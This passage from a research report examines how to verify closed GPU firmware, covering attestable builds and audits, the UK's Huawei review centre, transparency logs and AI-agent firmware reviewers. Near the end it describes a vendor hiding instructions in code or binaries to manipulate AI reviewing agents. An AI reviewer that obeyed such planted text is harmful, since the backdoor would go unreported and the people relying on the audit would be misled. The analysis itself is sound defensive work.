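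1. The vendor chooses a random number and asks a host, such as a cloud provider, to start a protected virtual machine. The hardware records the number before the machine starts.
2. The new machine creates an encryption key and returns an attestation covering its software, the random number and the key.
3. The vendor checks that the software is a published release of Kettle and that the random number is the one it chose, which shows that the machine is new.
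4. The vendor sends the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the machine, so the host sees only encrypted data.
5. After the build, the hardware signs another attestation, which covers a full record of the build.

This record is more detailed than Hugenroth and colleagues' certificate. It has separate hashes for the source, each outside package and each build tool, and Kettle combines them in a Merkle tree like the one in a transparency log. The tree lets a vendor prove that a build used a particular package without revealing the others. Kettle's own image is reproducible, so a verifier can rebuild it and calculate the measurement that a genuine Kettle machine should report.

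However, Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox to protect it from the build it is recording. Arko and Asad plan to add one, but they consider the chain of proof sound without it. That is reasonable if the threat is a dishonest host, which can't reach inside the protected machine, but a vendor that secretly approves firmware also writes the build scripts that run inside. The best system for a chipmaker's code would probably combine Kettle's confidential delivery and reproducible image with Hugenroth and colleagues' sandbox.

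### An automated audit of source the verifier never sees

With either system, the verifier of closed firmware learns only that the binary came from source with a certain hash. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes to run automated checks on the same source inside protected hardware and have the hardware sign the results. The verifier then has two certificates, which contain these values:

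build = (s, c, m)

audit = (s, c, x, a, v)

Here s is the hash of the source, c is the hash of the build settings, and m is the measurement of the finished binary. The audit certificate adds x, the hash of any private supporting material such as a mathematical proof, along with the audit's settings, a, and its results, v. The audit's settings and results are public, but everything else in the certificates is a hash or a measurement, so the verifier doesn't see the source or the binary.

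The verifier first gets the device's measurement through ordinary attestation. It then checks that genuine protected hardware signed both certificates while running the published build and audit programs, which must be open to inspection even though the firmware isn't. Finally, it checks that s and c are the same in both certificates and that m equals the device's measurement.

In the toy case, the vendor can't use the audit of its clean source to get the altered firmware accepted. The audit certificate contains s = 26, but the build certificate for binary 59 contains s = 83. The vendor would have to get the altered source through the audit.

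Audit methods differ in what they can reveal about closed firmware. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that none of the inputs tried caused a failure. Taint analysis traces where secret data can flow, so it is well suited to finding code that copies customers' data to an exposed place. A formal proof can establish that the code has a stated property under stated assumptions. Someone still has to choose the right property, because a proof about memory access wouldn't reveal a weakness in how the firmware generates keys.

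Because the audit programs and settings are public, a dishonest vendor can run them privately and adjust its backdoor until the audits detect nothing. It could also run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify in advance which audits they require.

Imamura's evaluation is a small proof of concept. A protected program on an Intel processor checked a Python script's syntax and scanned the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes in Python. It then produced a valid signed report linking the results to the script's hash. The test covered only the creation of an audit certificate. It didn't include an attestable build or the final comparison with a running device, and Imamura gives no figures for speed or for how many flaws the audit would catch. The test shows that an existing tool can run in protected hardware without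 changes to its algorithms, but GPU firmware is far harder to audit than a Python script.

AI systems could do some of this auditing, and they might find subtler problems than a fixed set of rules would. But Imamura notes that this would require a GPU with confidential computing, such as NVIDIA's. An AI audit of NVIDIA's firmware would then depend on NVIDIA's firmware, unless the auditor used another company's chip.

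In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the protected hardware by proving mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Imamura considers current methods impractical here because they need more computing resources as the computation being proved becomes more complex, and a software build or a fuzzing run is very complex.

### Reference values that rivals create together

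A state inspecting a rival's data centre may distrust the chip's designer and any values the designer supplies. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could then create the reference measurements jointly, by emulating a compliant start-up process on technology that keeps the inspected side's information confidential, such as confidential computing.

An emulator is a program that imitates a piece of hardware. The inspected side would presumably load its firmware into an emulated chip on a protected machine. The emulator would run measured boot and output the measurements. The inspector would then know which measurements to expect without seeing the code or needing to know how the chip calculates them.

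The proposal is a single sentence in an appendix, introduced with "one option may be", and it has no protocol or prototype. Somebody would have to write an emulator that produces the same measurements as the real chip, and the company best placed to do that is the distrusted chip designer. The two sides would also need a way to decide that the emulated firmware is compliant. If the inspected side loaded altered firmware, the emulator would correctly calculate its hash, and the inspector would add that hash to its own list of known-good values. An attestable audit could provide the missing compliance check by examining the source code of whatever the emulator runs.

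Baker and colleagues also warn that confidentiality-preserving technology is secure only if the inspector has other reasons to trust the underlying hardware and software. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a setup that could provide such reasons. The inspector supplies and physically secures a small group of computers, while the inspected side controls the surrounding room and limits what information leaves it. If the joint start-up ran on these computers, the inspector could trust the result because it had supplied the machines, and the inspected side could trust that its code stayed in the room. Both sides would then depend much less on a chip's built-in protections.

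Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the need for shared trusted hardware. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, they propose tapping every data cable between a computing cluster and the outside world and recording hashes of what passes through. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a facility check it in confidence. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Because this method checks what goes in and out of the cluster, an inspector would have less need to know which firmware the chips run.

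### The centre that examined Huawei's code

Governments and companies can also let people read the source code under controlled access. The United Kingdom did this for more than a decade with Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied equipment to UK telephone and internet providers. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 to examine Huawei's products for security problems on behalf of the UK government and those providers.

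The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes an unusual division of control over the centre. The centre belonged to a company that Huawei indirectly owned. But the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the UK intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the centre's work programme, and the centre's 39 staff generally needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, audited the centre's independence from Huawei every year.

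The reviewers were capable and productive. In 2020, despite the pandemic, they produced 30 reports, including 24 on individual products. In 2019, they found critical vulnerabilities in fixed-line network equipment, which the board attributed to particularly poor code. Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities and rewrote some of the code, and the centre then examined the new version.

#### Matching the source to the equipment

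For years, the reviewers' main difficulty was showing that the code they read was the code in the equipment. The NCSC wanted Huawei's builds to be repeatable so that the centre could routinely show that the binaries in UK networks matched what it built from its copy of the source. ITPro's *UK gov* quotes the board's warning that Huawei had not yet made the necessary changes part of its wider development process.

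In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the centre's staff could do high-quality work and that the audit had found no serious problem with its independence. But the centre still couldn't routinely confirm that the products it tested were the same as those in use, according to *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a summary of the board's findings by the law firm Skadden. Huawei's developers built the software on virtual machines that weren't clean, left unnecessary tools on them and managed the source code poorly. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* pointed out that Huawei could have given the reviewers a clean version and installed a backdoored one in the networks.

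The board's 2021 report records some progress during 2020, when Huawei supplied eight product builds for which the source could easily be linked to the deployed product and any differences easily explained. Huawei also committed to matching binaries for all official releases of the network products it sold in the UK from December 2020, ten years after the centre opened.

The centre had people who could judge the source but no reliable way to link it to the binary. An attestable build would have provided that link, though it doesn't assess the source itself. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest combining the two by having auditors sign log entries that vouch for a particular version of the source, alongside the certificates for binaries built from it. For a chip, the verifier could require both the audit entry and the build certificate before accepting a measurement.

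It is unclear how much of the trouble was specific to Huawei. *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (Gilmore, 2020) described the flaws as typical of the whole industry. Huawei called for all vendors to undergo an equally robust evaluation, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. A chipmaker with better build practices might need much less than ten years, but checking its firmware could still be slow even with access to the source.

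#### Pressure on the arrangement

The centre also depended on cooperation that other parties could withdraw. In 2020, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, a freedom the HCSEC Oversight Board insisted was vital. That December, the centre director's authority from Huawei to run the centre expired, and Huawei was late in renewing it. The board also reported that hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests that year. It judged that none of this had compromised the centre's work, but under a treaty, an inspected company could use similar delays to obstruct a review.

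The United States, a third country, caused more serious trouble when it placed Huawei's UK business, including the centre, under trade restrictions in May 2019. The restrictions reduced the centre's productivity, and Huawei and the NCSC eventually moved it into a separate company because that was the only way to keep it running. When the United States tightened its rules in 2020, the NCSC doubted that it could still provide enough assurance about certain Huawei products, so it advised operators to stop buying them. A review centre for AI chips would face the same risk, since several countries control parts of the supply chain.

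### Independent firmware reviews under OCP S.A.F.E.

A lighter form of review already exists for data-centre hardware. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project (2023), a nonprofit that develops shared designs for data centres, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, or S.A.F.E. Before this, large cloud companies commissioned private audits. Microsoft, which developed the programme with Google, says the assurances usually reached only the company that paid for the audit. One-off audits also missed problems that later firmware updates introduced.

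Under S.A.F.E., a device maker chooses a reviewer from a list of approved security firms that includes NCC Group, IOActive and Atredis Partners. The review starts with a description of the attacks the device should withstand (a threat model) and may extend to physical attacks on the chip. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), the maker receives a confidential full report, and the reviewer digitally signs a short version for publication. The Open Compute Project displays these short reports next to the devices in its online marketplace.

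A verifier can link the reviewer's signed statement to the measurements in a device's attestation. It could therefore accept a firmware version only if the maker had signed it and an approved reviewer had examined it. The IETF's manifest format already allows this second signature.

But the reviewer's signed short report gives assurance only that the reviewer followed the standard approach. NCC Group's *OCP SAFE How To* explains that a S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result. A companion set of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., would give reviewers a standard to measure the firmware against, so that a report could confirm compliance, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

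A review also covers only one version of the firmware. Reviewers offer smaller follow-up reviews of the changes in each update, but requiring one for every release would delay urgent fixes.

S.A.F.E. covers GPUs in principle, and Microsoft reported that AMD was prototyping a short-form audit for its Instinct MI300X, an AI chip, which is a promising start but not a completed review. Microsoft hired NCC Group to review the Caliptra root of trust in August and September 2023, and NCC Group (2023) published the full 71-page report. Caliptra is open source, however, so its developers had little to keep confidential. The maker of closed GPU firmware would probably want to keep the full report confidential, and customers would have to rely on the short one.

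### Where the trust goes

All these arrangements make it harder for the vendor to act alone, but they do so by giving someone else the power to vouch for its firmware. The table shows what a dishonest vendor would need to get the toy chip's altered firmware accepted under each one.

| What the verifier requires | What the vendor would need |
|---|---|
| An attestable build of closed source | Nothing more, since the altered source gets a valid certificate |
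| An attestable build and an automated audit | A change that the audit misses, or forged certificates |
| Human review of the source | A clean version to show the reviewers, or a careless or dishonest reviewer |
| Human review and an attestable build | A careless or dishonest reviewer, or a forged build certificate |

Forging a certificate means defeating the protected hardware. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that its guarantees fail if the secrets inside a chip leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips. An attacker with a signing key could link any source hash to any binary without running a build. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from current hardware by tapping the memory connection with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Software flaws are common too. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found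 in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.

A vendor should therefore not host the build on its own premises, because it has a motive to extract the key and would have physical access to the machine. Imamura recommends a neutral host and suggests cloud providers, whose data centres are hard for outsiders to enter. This seems a good solution for a customer who worries about NVIDIA. It is less convincing between the United States and China, because each country has legal power over its own cloud companies, so the other would not regard them as neutral.

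The protected machine also has firmware, which verifiers generally accept because Intel or AMD vouches for it. An ordinary customer still gains a good deal, since NVIDIA would need another company's help, or a flaw in that company's hardware, to forge a certificate. A Chinese inspector gains less, because all three companies are American.

Hugenroth and colleagues propose to spread this trust by running the same reproducible build on protected hardware from several makers. If all the binaries match, the verifier needs to trust only one of the makers and doesn't have to decide which. Rival states could each include a machine of their own design. This works well for public source, but secret source stays secret only if every machine is secure. NVIDIA would have to send its code to a Chinese-designed machine and trust that the machine didn't leak it. Putting that machine in a room that NVIDIA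 or the US government controls, as in Baker and colleagues' arrangement, would reduce the risk.

The value of human review depends heavily on who chooses the reviewers and what they do with what they learn. Under S.A.F.E., a device maker picks its own reviewer from the approved list, and a firm that wants repeat business may hesitate to be harsh. The UK avoided this by using people its government had cleared, but a third country would have had to take the UK's word for their findings. A state's reviewers may also find flaws that its intelligence services would rather exploit than report. The Huawei centre reported vulnerabilities to the company, and Huawei fixed all those reported in 2020. But nobody outside could have confirmed that the reviewers reported everything they found, and a chipmaker asked to open its source code to a rival state would have good reason to worry that some flaws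 would be held back.

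## Whether anyone examines what is published

The UK centre that reviewed Huawei's code employed staff to read it. Publishing a log or source code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it, and it deters a vendor from secretly approving a change only if the vendor expects somebody to look. The longest record of whether people look comes from web certificates, which certificate authorities have been adding to public logs for more than a decade.

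### Symantec's certificates for Google

On 14 September 2015 the certificate authority Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the public logs. It was an extended-validation certificate, a type that Chrome had required authorities to log since that January. Markham (2015) told a Mozilla mailing list in *Pre-cert misissuance* that the certificate was valid for only one day and that Symantec had dismissed people over it.

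The log then helped Google show that the problem was bigger than Symantec thought. Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Sleevi (2015) reports that Google found several more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Symantec audited itself again and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

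This is about the best result a log has produced. Outsiders took minutes to find certificates that the company's own investigation had missed, and the company faced consequences within weeks. But only one of the affected organisations seems to have been watching the log. According to Opera's *Misissued certificates*, the browser maker learned about the false certificates in its name when somebody told it the following week. It may not have been able to find them itself, because certificate authorities didn't yet have to log ordinary certificates.

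### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in public logs, but Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

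Even then, Cloudflare's own monitoring didn't find the certificates. Somebody posted about a suspicious one on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for disclosing security flaws, and its staff misjudged both. On 3 September a message to a public mailing list reached the right team. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, began blocking the certificates within eleven hours, and by the next morning Fina had revoked the three that were still valid.

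Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Fina also said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare couldn't confirm this.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates logs and alerts its customers to false certificates. It said it missed them because its alerts didn't cover certificates for numeric addresses, its filters couldn't handle the number of certificates issued for its many names, and the alerts were so noisy that it had left them off for some of its domains.

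Cloudflare called the detection of the rogue certificates lucky, because most programs that use its DNS service don't require certificates to be in a log. Fina, the certificate authority that issued them, might not have logged them, although it told iTnews that logging was standard procedure (*Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*).

Google noticed a false certificate issued in its name within four days, but Cloudflare took a year and a half, although the entries were just as public. A vendor planning to approve altered firmware couldn't know in advance how soon anyone would notice. That uncertainty provides some deterrence, but not much if the vendor needs access for only a few weeks.

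Noise would be less of a problem in a firmware log than in certificate logs, because a chipmaker releases far fewer versions than authorities issue certificates. But firmware monitoring could have a gap like the one in Cloudflare's alerts, because someone who monitors only the common boards would miss an altered version disguised as an update for a rare one. Outsiders would also find a false entry harder to recognise than Google or Cloudflare did.

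### Logs behind phones and private AI services

Several companies now publish logs of their software, and these logs are closer to what a chipmaker would run. Apple, Meta and Google each publish one for a service that processes phone users' AI requests on protected servers, and each company promises that even it can't read the requests. Google also publishes a log for Pixel phones.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute | Google Pixel firmware |
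|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the log contains | Measurements of all code on the servers | Hashes of server images and AI prompts | Hashes of server programs | Records of official firmware versions |
| Who runs it | Apple | Cloudflare | Google | Google |
| Whether devices refuse unlogged software | Yes | WhatsApp rejects servers that show tampering, and Meta must log approved code | No, Google's internal systems check the servers | No, owners have to check for themselves |
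| What else is public | All binaries and some source | Binary images, which outsiders can't rebuild from source | Little at launch in 2025 | Binaries and much of Android's source |
| Who looks | Researchers, for rewards | Hired auditors, and researchers for rewards | Hired auditors with internal access | Owners who choose to |
| What outsiders have found | A serious flaw, published in July 2026 | 28 issues before launch, eight of them severe | Gaps in the tools for checking the log | Nothing widely reported |

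#### Apple

Apple's system is the strongest of the four. *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the public log. Apple promises to publish the binaries of every release within 90 days of logging it, including two pieces of low-level firmware in unencrypted form. New software could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders can read it.

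Apple also encourages outsiders to examine what it publishes. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log's consistency, download a release and run it in a simulated server. Apple has released the source code of certain key components under a restrictive licence and pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

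At least one person, Drinor Selmanaj, has examined what Apple publishes. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how Selmanaj used Apple's simulated server and published source code to find a flaw in the program that sets up each server. An attacker could have used it to write files with full system privileges and redirect the server's operational data to another machine. Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000 (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026).

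This flaw was in software that Apple had approved, so the log would not have flagged it. Finding it took someone with the source code, a way to run it and a financial reason to spend the time. The flaw was an ordinary bug, but the same kind of reading might expose a deliberate one. A log of closed GPU firmware would give researchers only the binary, which would make such a flaw harder to find.

Apple may soon provide a much closer comparison. In June 2026 it announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where the service runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says its transparency rules cover every component "from firmware through the host and guest OS stacks to application code", and promises to publish all binaries. It also keeps an append-only list of the hardware in use. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*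 (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says Apple and Google built the host software as open source so that outsiders could inspect it.

If "all binaries" includes the firmware on NVIDIA's GPUs, this would be the closest thing yet to a public log of AI chip firmware. The announcement doesn't mention GPU firmware, and Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

#### Meta

Meta's service summarises WhatsApp messages. Unlike Apple and Google, Meta has another company keep its log. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) says that Cloudflare maintains the log, which records signed server images and hashes of the prompts that Meta gives its AI model. Meta therefore can't rewrite the log without Cloudflare's help, though users still have to trust Cloudflare to be honest.

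Six people from the security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks examining the system before launch (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*). Three of the 28 issues they found would have prevented outside researchers from identifying every server image that handled users' data. Meta fixed all three, but it took auditors with inside access to discover that the log was incomplete, because outsiders monitoring it wouldn't have known what they were missing.

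Other flaws could not have shown up in the log. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the servers loaded some settings, and tables describing their hardware, without measuring them. A malicious insider could have changed either one, and the attestation would have stayed valid. The server's measurement would still have matched the log, so monitoring the log would not have revealed the change. Meta has fixed both problems.

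Hess and colleagues also found that outsiders couldn't rebuild Meta's images from public source code, as with most deployments that rely on attestation. They recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it. For security fixes that have to stay secret longer, they suggested that Meta hire an independent reviewer to examine the change and report the result publicly. A chipmaker that can't publish its firmware could also hire such a reviewer.

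The GPU received the least attention. Hess and colleagues didn't review NVIDIA's firmware or drivers. They found that the part of the service running AI models on GPUs didn't verify NVIDIA's attestation. They recommended a separate review of that system once Meta had finished it.

#### Google

Google's Private AI Compute publishes the hash of each server program before the program handles any requests. The user's phone trusts a key that Google holds and doesn't check these hashes. Google's internal systems let a server use that key only after checking the server's attestation. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), concludes that this gives strong protection against a malicious employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data if it decided to.

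They also tried the procedure for checking the log and found it incomplete. Google's instructions didn't explain how to confirm that the keys used to approve programs were genuine, so the check would have passed even with an attacker's key. It was also unclear whether the log covered settings files that affect security. At the time, only Google and auditors it gave internal access could check whether anyone had compromised the system.

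Google said then that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations and to expand its rewards for finding flaws. Its log already commits it to a particular list of programs, which could be useful evidence after an incident. But the public could examine only hashes, and a GPU firmware log that held only hashes would have the same limitation.

Almost everything that outsiders have found in these three AI services came from hired auditors or from a researcher who could earn a reward. That is a reason to budget from the beginning for monitoring a firmware log. Anderson and colleagues' work on Google's service took 100 person-days, and a review of that size for every firmware release would be expensive.

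### AI agents as reviewers

AI could make this work much cheaper. In *MJOLNIR* (November 2026), MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues describe a system of AI agents that looks for security flaws in roots of trust. They tested it on open-source firmware and hardware designs from three projects: Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, which is firmware for chips that check a server's other components.

General-purpose AI reviewers struggle with such code because many of its flaws don't cause a crash. A program may work perfectly while accepting a command from a component that shouldn't be allowed to send it. The code also contains deliberate repetition, which protects against physical attacks but looks like a mistake. Mjolnir therefore gives its agents a description of each project's security goals, at most 90 lines long, and works in stages:

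1. One agent surveys the project and summarises its structure, its security boundaries and the odd-looking patterns that are intentional.
2. Other agents each read one source file, follow connections to other files, and report possible flaws.
3. Another agent merges reports of the same flaw.
4. A reviewing agent, instructed to be sceptical, rejects reports that the source code doesn't support.
5. A further agent tries to demonstrate each remaining flaw with a test that runs in the project's own test system.
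6. An automated check looks for changes to the code under test, and the reviewing agent then judges whether the test really demonstrates the flaw.

The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs.

| Target | Lines of code | Confirmed findings | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, main firmware | 12,500 | 37, over nine scans | $8 to $180 |
| Caliptra, controller start-up and messaging | 12,800 | 9 | $114 |
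| Caliptra, identities for other components | 14,300 | 0 | $39 |
| OpenTitan, early boot firmware | 1,300 | 3 | $47 |
| OpenTitan, top level of a chip design | 23,500 | 5 | $146 |
| OpenPRoT, platform services | 7,800 | 10 | $60 |

The number of separate bugs is probably below 64, because MacDonald and colleagues didn't remove repeats across the nine scans of Caliptra's main firmware. They also counted missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with a further ability, such as physical access. Maintainers who labelled the same findings on that firmware agreed with each other only 51% of the time, mainly because one of them gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on its own.

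Even so, the results are impressive for the price. One scan of all six targets with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model MacDonald and colleagues used most, would cost about $590. Anyone could already read the code, and Microsoft had paid for a human review of Caliptra in 2023, though the firmware has changed since. Either human readers had missed these flaws or nobody had looked closely enough at the relevant code.

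Three root-of-trust projects now routinely run Mjolnir on proposed changes to their code, and it scanned more than 800 changes in four months. An automated tool can examine every change, including those that volunteers might skip because they don't find them interesting.

#### What the agents miss

MacDonald and colleagues also tested Mjolnir on 34 known bugs in Caliptra, all fixed after the AI models' training data ended. Mjolnir found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. The best simple alternative, a single agent using the same model, found 7 and 12. Even with Gemini 4 Argon, Mjolnir missed half of the bugs, although it found all five that were serious enough to have a public advisory.

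With Flash, the agents that read the files found 18 of the 34, but the reviewing stages wrongly dismissed eight of those. Results also varied between scans. In five Flash scans of the same firmware, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan. Running several scans, preferably with different models, would catch more and is affordable at these prices.

Mjolnir's success doesn't carry over directly to closed GPU firmware, because its agents read source code and design documents and use the project's own simulators to test suspected flaws. An outsider with a binary from NVIDIA would have none of these. MacDonald and colleagues mention three other systems in which AI agents analyse firmware binaries, but those search for input-handling errors in internet-connected consumer devices. Finding an improper permission in a GPU's memory controls from the binary alone is probably harder, because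 the analyst first has to work out what the permissions should be.

MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code under review contains nothing meant to manipulate the agents, such as hidden instructions in comments. That assumption holds for an honest open-source project, but a vendor hiding a backdoor would have a strong reason to include such instructions, and could put them in a binary too. The vendor could also test its backdoor against the agents before release, as it could with any public audit tool.

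But the vendor can test only against the models available at the time, while anyone can scan published binaries again later with a better model. Gemini 4 Argon found 17 of the known bugs where Flash had found 10, and its scans of Caliptra's main firmware cost less ($31 on average, compared with $180). If progress continues at close to this rate, a backdoor that nobody can find at release may be easy to find two years later. This is a reason to publish binaries even when few people can analyse them today, and it makes permanent storage of every logged version more valuable.

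### A log of closed GPU firmware

If NVIDIA published a log of every approved firmware version along with the binaries, simple irregularities, such as two different hashes for one version, would probably be found fairly quickly, because a program could easily check for them. NVIDIA could recognise an entry made with a stolen key, but the 1.1.1.1 certificates suggest that it might not notice for a long time, so customers shouldn't leave the monitoring to NVIDIA.

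People are much less likely to notice altered code inside a normal-looking release. The record of these logs contains no case of an outsider catching a deliberate change by reading a closed binary. Apple's experience is encouraging, but the researcher had some source code and a working simulator. Without comparable tools and rewards from NVIDIA, a few specialists would probably analyse a few releases, and most binaries would probably go unread until AI tools for analysing them improve.

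The log would also need to contain readable binaries. With hashes alone, people could detect irregular entries but would have no code to examine, and encrypted firmware would be little better. If the chip loaded settings without measuring them, as Meta's servers did, those settings would not appear in the log.

### Planting changes to see who notices

If the people monitoring a firmware log report nothing for a long time, it could mean that they checked and found nothing wrong, or that nobody checked. One way to tell would be to plant changes on purpose and see whether anyone reports them.

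NVIDIA could occasionally log a release containing a harmless alteration, such as a hidden command that does nothing, and offer a reward to whoever reported it first. Some of the planted changes should be irregular log entries and others altered code in an ordinary-looking release, because the two are likely to be detected at very different rates. An independent party would have to hold a sealed list of the planted changes from the start, so that NVIDIA couldn't dismiss a real backdoor as one of the tests.

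If outsiders detect each planted change with probability d within a year, and detections are independent, the chance that they miss all n changes is (1 − d)ⁿ. With ten planted changes and a detection rate of 30%, this is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Missing all ten would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is below 30%. If people reported most of the planted changes within weeks, a vendor would have to expect them to expose a real secret change quickly too. The rewards would probably make detection more likely than it would be without them, so the result would apply only while NVIDIA kept paying them.

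Apple's use of NVIDIA GPUs could show sooner whether anyone examines published firmware. If Apple publishes the GPU firmware in readable form, it will be clear within a year or two whether outside researchers publish serious analyses of it. If they don't, despite Apple's tools and rewards, a log without such tools or rewards is unlikely to attract more attention.

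## Whether a vendor or state could still get altered firmware accepted

Planted changes would measure how quickly outsiders notice altered firmware, but by the time they notice, verifiers have already accepted it. A stricter verifier could refuse some of it from the start. To see how much, it helps to try the same eight attacks against four acceptance rules:

- Signature alone: the verifier accepts any value in a manifest that the maker has signed, as it does today.
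- Signature and log: the verifier also requires a receipt from a public log with witnesses.
- Signature and rebuilds: the verifier also requires several independent rebuilders to confirm that the published source gives the same value.
- Signature, log and rebuilds together.

The comparison assumes that the log includes the binaries and that rebuilders use only source code that anyone can download. It also assumes that the chip reports its measurements accurately, since false measurements would defeat all four rules.

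In the table, "prevented" means the verifier rejects the altered or flawed firmware. "Exposed later" means the verifier accepts it, but someone could discover the problem from public evidence. "Missed" means the verifier accepts it and the arrangement does not help anyone discover the problem.

| Case | Signature alone | With a log | With rebuilds | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special version for one customer | Missed | Exposed later | Prevented | Prevented |
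| State order with a gag | Missed | Exposed later, if an outsider recognises it | Prevented, if enough rebuilders are abroad | Prevented, if enough rebuilders are abroad |
| Stolen signing key | Missed | Exposed later, probably by the maker | Prevented | Prevented |
| Tampered build machine | Missed | Exposed later, if someone analyses the binary | Prevented | Prevented |
| Harmful change in published source | Exposed later, if someone reads the source | Exposed later, if someone reads the source | Exposed later, if someone reads the source | Exposed later, if someone reads the source |
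| Verification service that always reports a pass | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Log and witnesses under one government | Missed | Missed | Prevented, if enough rebuilders are abroad | Prevented, if enough rebuilders are abroad |
| Rollback to a flawed version | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The two columns with rebuilds apply only to firmware with public source. NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed-source and has no public log of this kind, so the first column applies to its customers.

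### A special version for one customer

If the maker signs a list containing 70, the altered firmware's value, for a single customer, a signature check alone will accept it. If the value must also appear in a public log, the maker has to publish 70 first. If independent rebuilders must also reproduce the value from published source code, the attack fails unless the maker publishes the altered source too.

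These protections disappear if verifiers treat the extra evidence as optional. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an issuer can register some statements and withhold others, so they advise against accepting any statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted log. If receipts were introduced gradually, an attacker could leave out the receipt while many other manifests still had none.

In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to make something very similar to altered chip firmware so the FBI could get into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple would have had to sign a version of its software that removed the limits on guessing the passcode and ran only on that phone. Apple refused and fought the order in public. In late March the government dropped its demand because somebody else had helped it unlock the phone, so no appeals court decided whether the government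 could compel Apple to comply.

A secret order would be more dangerous because the vendor couldn't warn anyone. Secrecy weakens a log more than it weakens rebuilds. The vendor would log 70 as a routine release and, if a monitor asked about it, would have to stay silent or give a false explanation. Rebuilders don't need the vendor's help to report that the published source doesn't produce 70. To hide the change, the state would also have to make them report a false match, and it would have much less power over those in other countries.

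A log might still help a vendor resist such an order. If verifiers reject unlogged firmware, the vendor can't comply without publishing a log entry, so it could argue in court that the order can't be kept completely secret. It is hard to predict how much weight a judge would give this argument.

### China's questions about the H20

Even the suspicion of a backdoor can do damage when nobody can check whether one exists. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip the company designed for China to comply with US export rules. The US government had let sales resume about two weeks earlier. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts, who supposedly said that NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely.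 According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked for explanations and "relevant proof materials".

The regulator also referred to calls by US lawmakers for tracking technology in exported chips. A bill introduced that May would have required "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling. These proposals gave China a reason to worry about future chips but weren't evidence about the H20. CPO Magazine noted at the time that no public evidence supported the accusation.

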